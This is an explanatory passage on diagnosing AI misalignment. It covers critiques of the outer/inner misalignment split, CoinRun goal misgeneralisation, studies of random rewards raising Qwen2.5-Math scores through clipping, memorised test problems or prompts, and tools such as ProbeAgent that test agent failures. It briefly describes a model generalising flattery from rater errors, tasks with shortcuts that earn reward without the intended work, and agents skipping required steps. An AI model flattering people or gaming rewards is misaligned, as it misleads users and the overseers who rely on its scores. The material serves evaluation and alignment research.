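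The forum post *Outer vs inner misalignment* classes a failure as outer if it comes mainly from incorrect rewards during training, and as inner if it comes mainly from inductive biases. But many failures have both causes. If raters mistakenly reward flattery in one answer out of a hundred, and the model then flatters everyone, both the raters' mistake and the way the model generalised from it contributed.

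Even specialists apply the labels inconsistently. Another forum post, *Pop quiz*, describes giving two scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. The second scenario was the first with more information added, yet a majority classified the first as outer misalignment and almost everyone classified the second as inner misalignment. The post concludes that sorting failures this way is misguided. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* suggests that people should first decide which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. A similar agreement would settle the CoinRun dispute. If the designers had agreed that the training levels should separate the coin from the wall, the failure would be in the levels.

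The outer and inner division leaves out failures of ability. KataGo was trained to win and apparently pursued that goal when it lost to the ring attack, but it misjudged the position. An agent that never finds a reward in Montezuma's Revenge also has a correct objective, but it explores poorly. The division also has no separate category for the choice of training problems, which was the easiest thing to fix in CoinRun.

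The four-part scheme leaves out what the trained system is trying to do. Suppose one agent learned to seek coins and another learned to run right. Their records from the original CoinRun levels could be identical, so both would pass every check on their training. Engineers could tell them apart only by testing them in new levels or examining their networks.

Alex Turner, a researcher at CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley, criticised the division into outer and inner alignment for a different reason. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) summarises his argument. One common strategy is to express what people want in a training objective, train an AI on it, and make the AI care only about that objective. Turner argues that each step adds either a serious, unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. The four-part scheme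 doesn't assume that the agent cares about its score. The critic's feedback only has to lead to good changes in the performance element, whatever the agent ends up pursuing.

### Random rewards that raise test scores

Training can raise a model's scores on a respected test even when the critic is bad, so the critic still needs checking when scores rise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help other families of models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

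Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, so without clipping the pushes would cancel on average. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has an allowed range of 0.4 to 0.6. If its probability leaves that range, clipping removes the pushes that would take it further away, and the remaining pushes tend to bring it back. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore affects this token only after a fall, when the remaining pushes tend to raise its probability again. As a result, tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely.

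This may have strengthened a useful habit in Qwen, which often reasons by writing code that it doesn't run. The share of its answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90% with random or otherwise uninformative rewards.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the model was mostly recalling test problems from its earlier training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the rest. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly.

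The researchers also trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic that it could not have seen before. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, while random ones made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. But this test differed from MATH500 in its scoring as well as its novelty. The answers had so many decimal places that the researchers gave partial credit for being close, so the correct reward carried more information than a right-or-wrong score.

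Part of the gain on MATH500 may not have been learning in the usual sense. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much worse when they put the questions in a chat format. Much of the apparent improvement from training only restored the accuracy the model already had without that format.

Later studies found gains from random rewards that neither clipping nor memory fully explains. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report such gains in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to stronger models because those models give fewer wrong answers to reinforce. If a coin toss decides whether each answer is rewarded, a model that gets seven out of eight answers right has an average of half a wrong answer rewarded per problem, compared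 with three for a model that gets only two right. They also cite work by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answer quality was enough to explain the gains. The researchers took two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after some training on more selective data. Each version wrote a set of answers to synthetic arithmetic problems, and the researchers gave the answers random rewards. They then trained both versions on each set, with 16 runs for every combination. Within each set, both learners trained on the same answers and rewards, so any difference in their results had to come from the learners.

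| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. The problems were synthetic, which also counts against memory as the only cause. However, random rewards only sometimes led this model to a much better policy. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained an average of about 0.4.

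The prompt mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction may have prompted a way of working that the model had already learned and that random rewards could sometimes strengthen.

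*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, leaves the cause open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. It also reports that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics test.

Rising test scores don't show that the critic is sound. In the original experiment, correct rewards raised scores only 7.7 points more than random ones did. Engineers can check how much their critic contributes by training a second copy of the model with random rewards. They should also use new test problems and more than one family of models, since a result from Qwen on an old test may not hold for other models or tests.

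### Automatic diagnosis of agents

Several recent tools diagnose language-model agents from records of what they did. Who&When is a set of failures in which people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. AgentRx locates the error by checking each step against constraints, and AgentDebug gives the agent feedback on the errors it finds, for use in later attempts. MAST classifies the ways groups of agents fail. A record of one failure can suggest a cause but can't show whether the agent would make the same mistake elsewhere.

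*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving the agent new tasks. Suppose an agent calculates a total from a spreadsheet but stops without saving the report. A language model reads the record and proposes that the agent tends to stop after the calculation. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting, such as a database query whose result the agent must save in another format. The system classes the mistake as a recurring behaviour if the agent repeats it in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three, and as specific to the original task if it never recurs.

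Many plausible explanations failed this test. Of the 119 that reached it, 94 had at least three siblings. Among these, the mistake never recurred for 48, recurred occasionally for 26, and met the standard for recurring behaviour for only 20. But three siblings is a small sample. An agent that makes a mistake in half of all suitable settings will still avoid it in all three siblings one time in eight. Some of the classifications may also be wrong, because a language model judges whether two mistakes are the same.

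Across 22 combinations of model and surrounding software, the system collected 1,244 failures and wrote 536 descriptions of how agents fail. One describes agents that keep planning an action without taking it, and another describes agents that transfer a customer to a human and then skip the remaining steps. Two people checked the descriptions for 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of similar but incorrect ones. This supports the descriptions' accuracy about what went wrong, but it doesn't test whether the proposed causes are right.

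The system also has to check its own critics, because otherwise it could blame a good agent for a faulty test. Of 1,451 attempts to build a task, it rejected 349 because the reference solution failed or because doing nothing was enough to pass. A reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed those checks. In 565 attempts it found shortcuts that earned the reward without the intended work, and in 255 it found unstated requirements.

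ProbeAgent examines the performance element, which includes both the model and the software that runs it. Huang and colleagues compared nine pairs of agents that differed only in the version of the model or in the software. Four of the nine shared at least one specific kind of failure, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs, so some mistakes seem to persist when either component changes. The tests don't show whether such a mistake came from the critic, the learning element or the choice of training problems. To find out, engineers would need the training records, which usually only the model's developer has.
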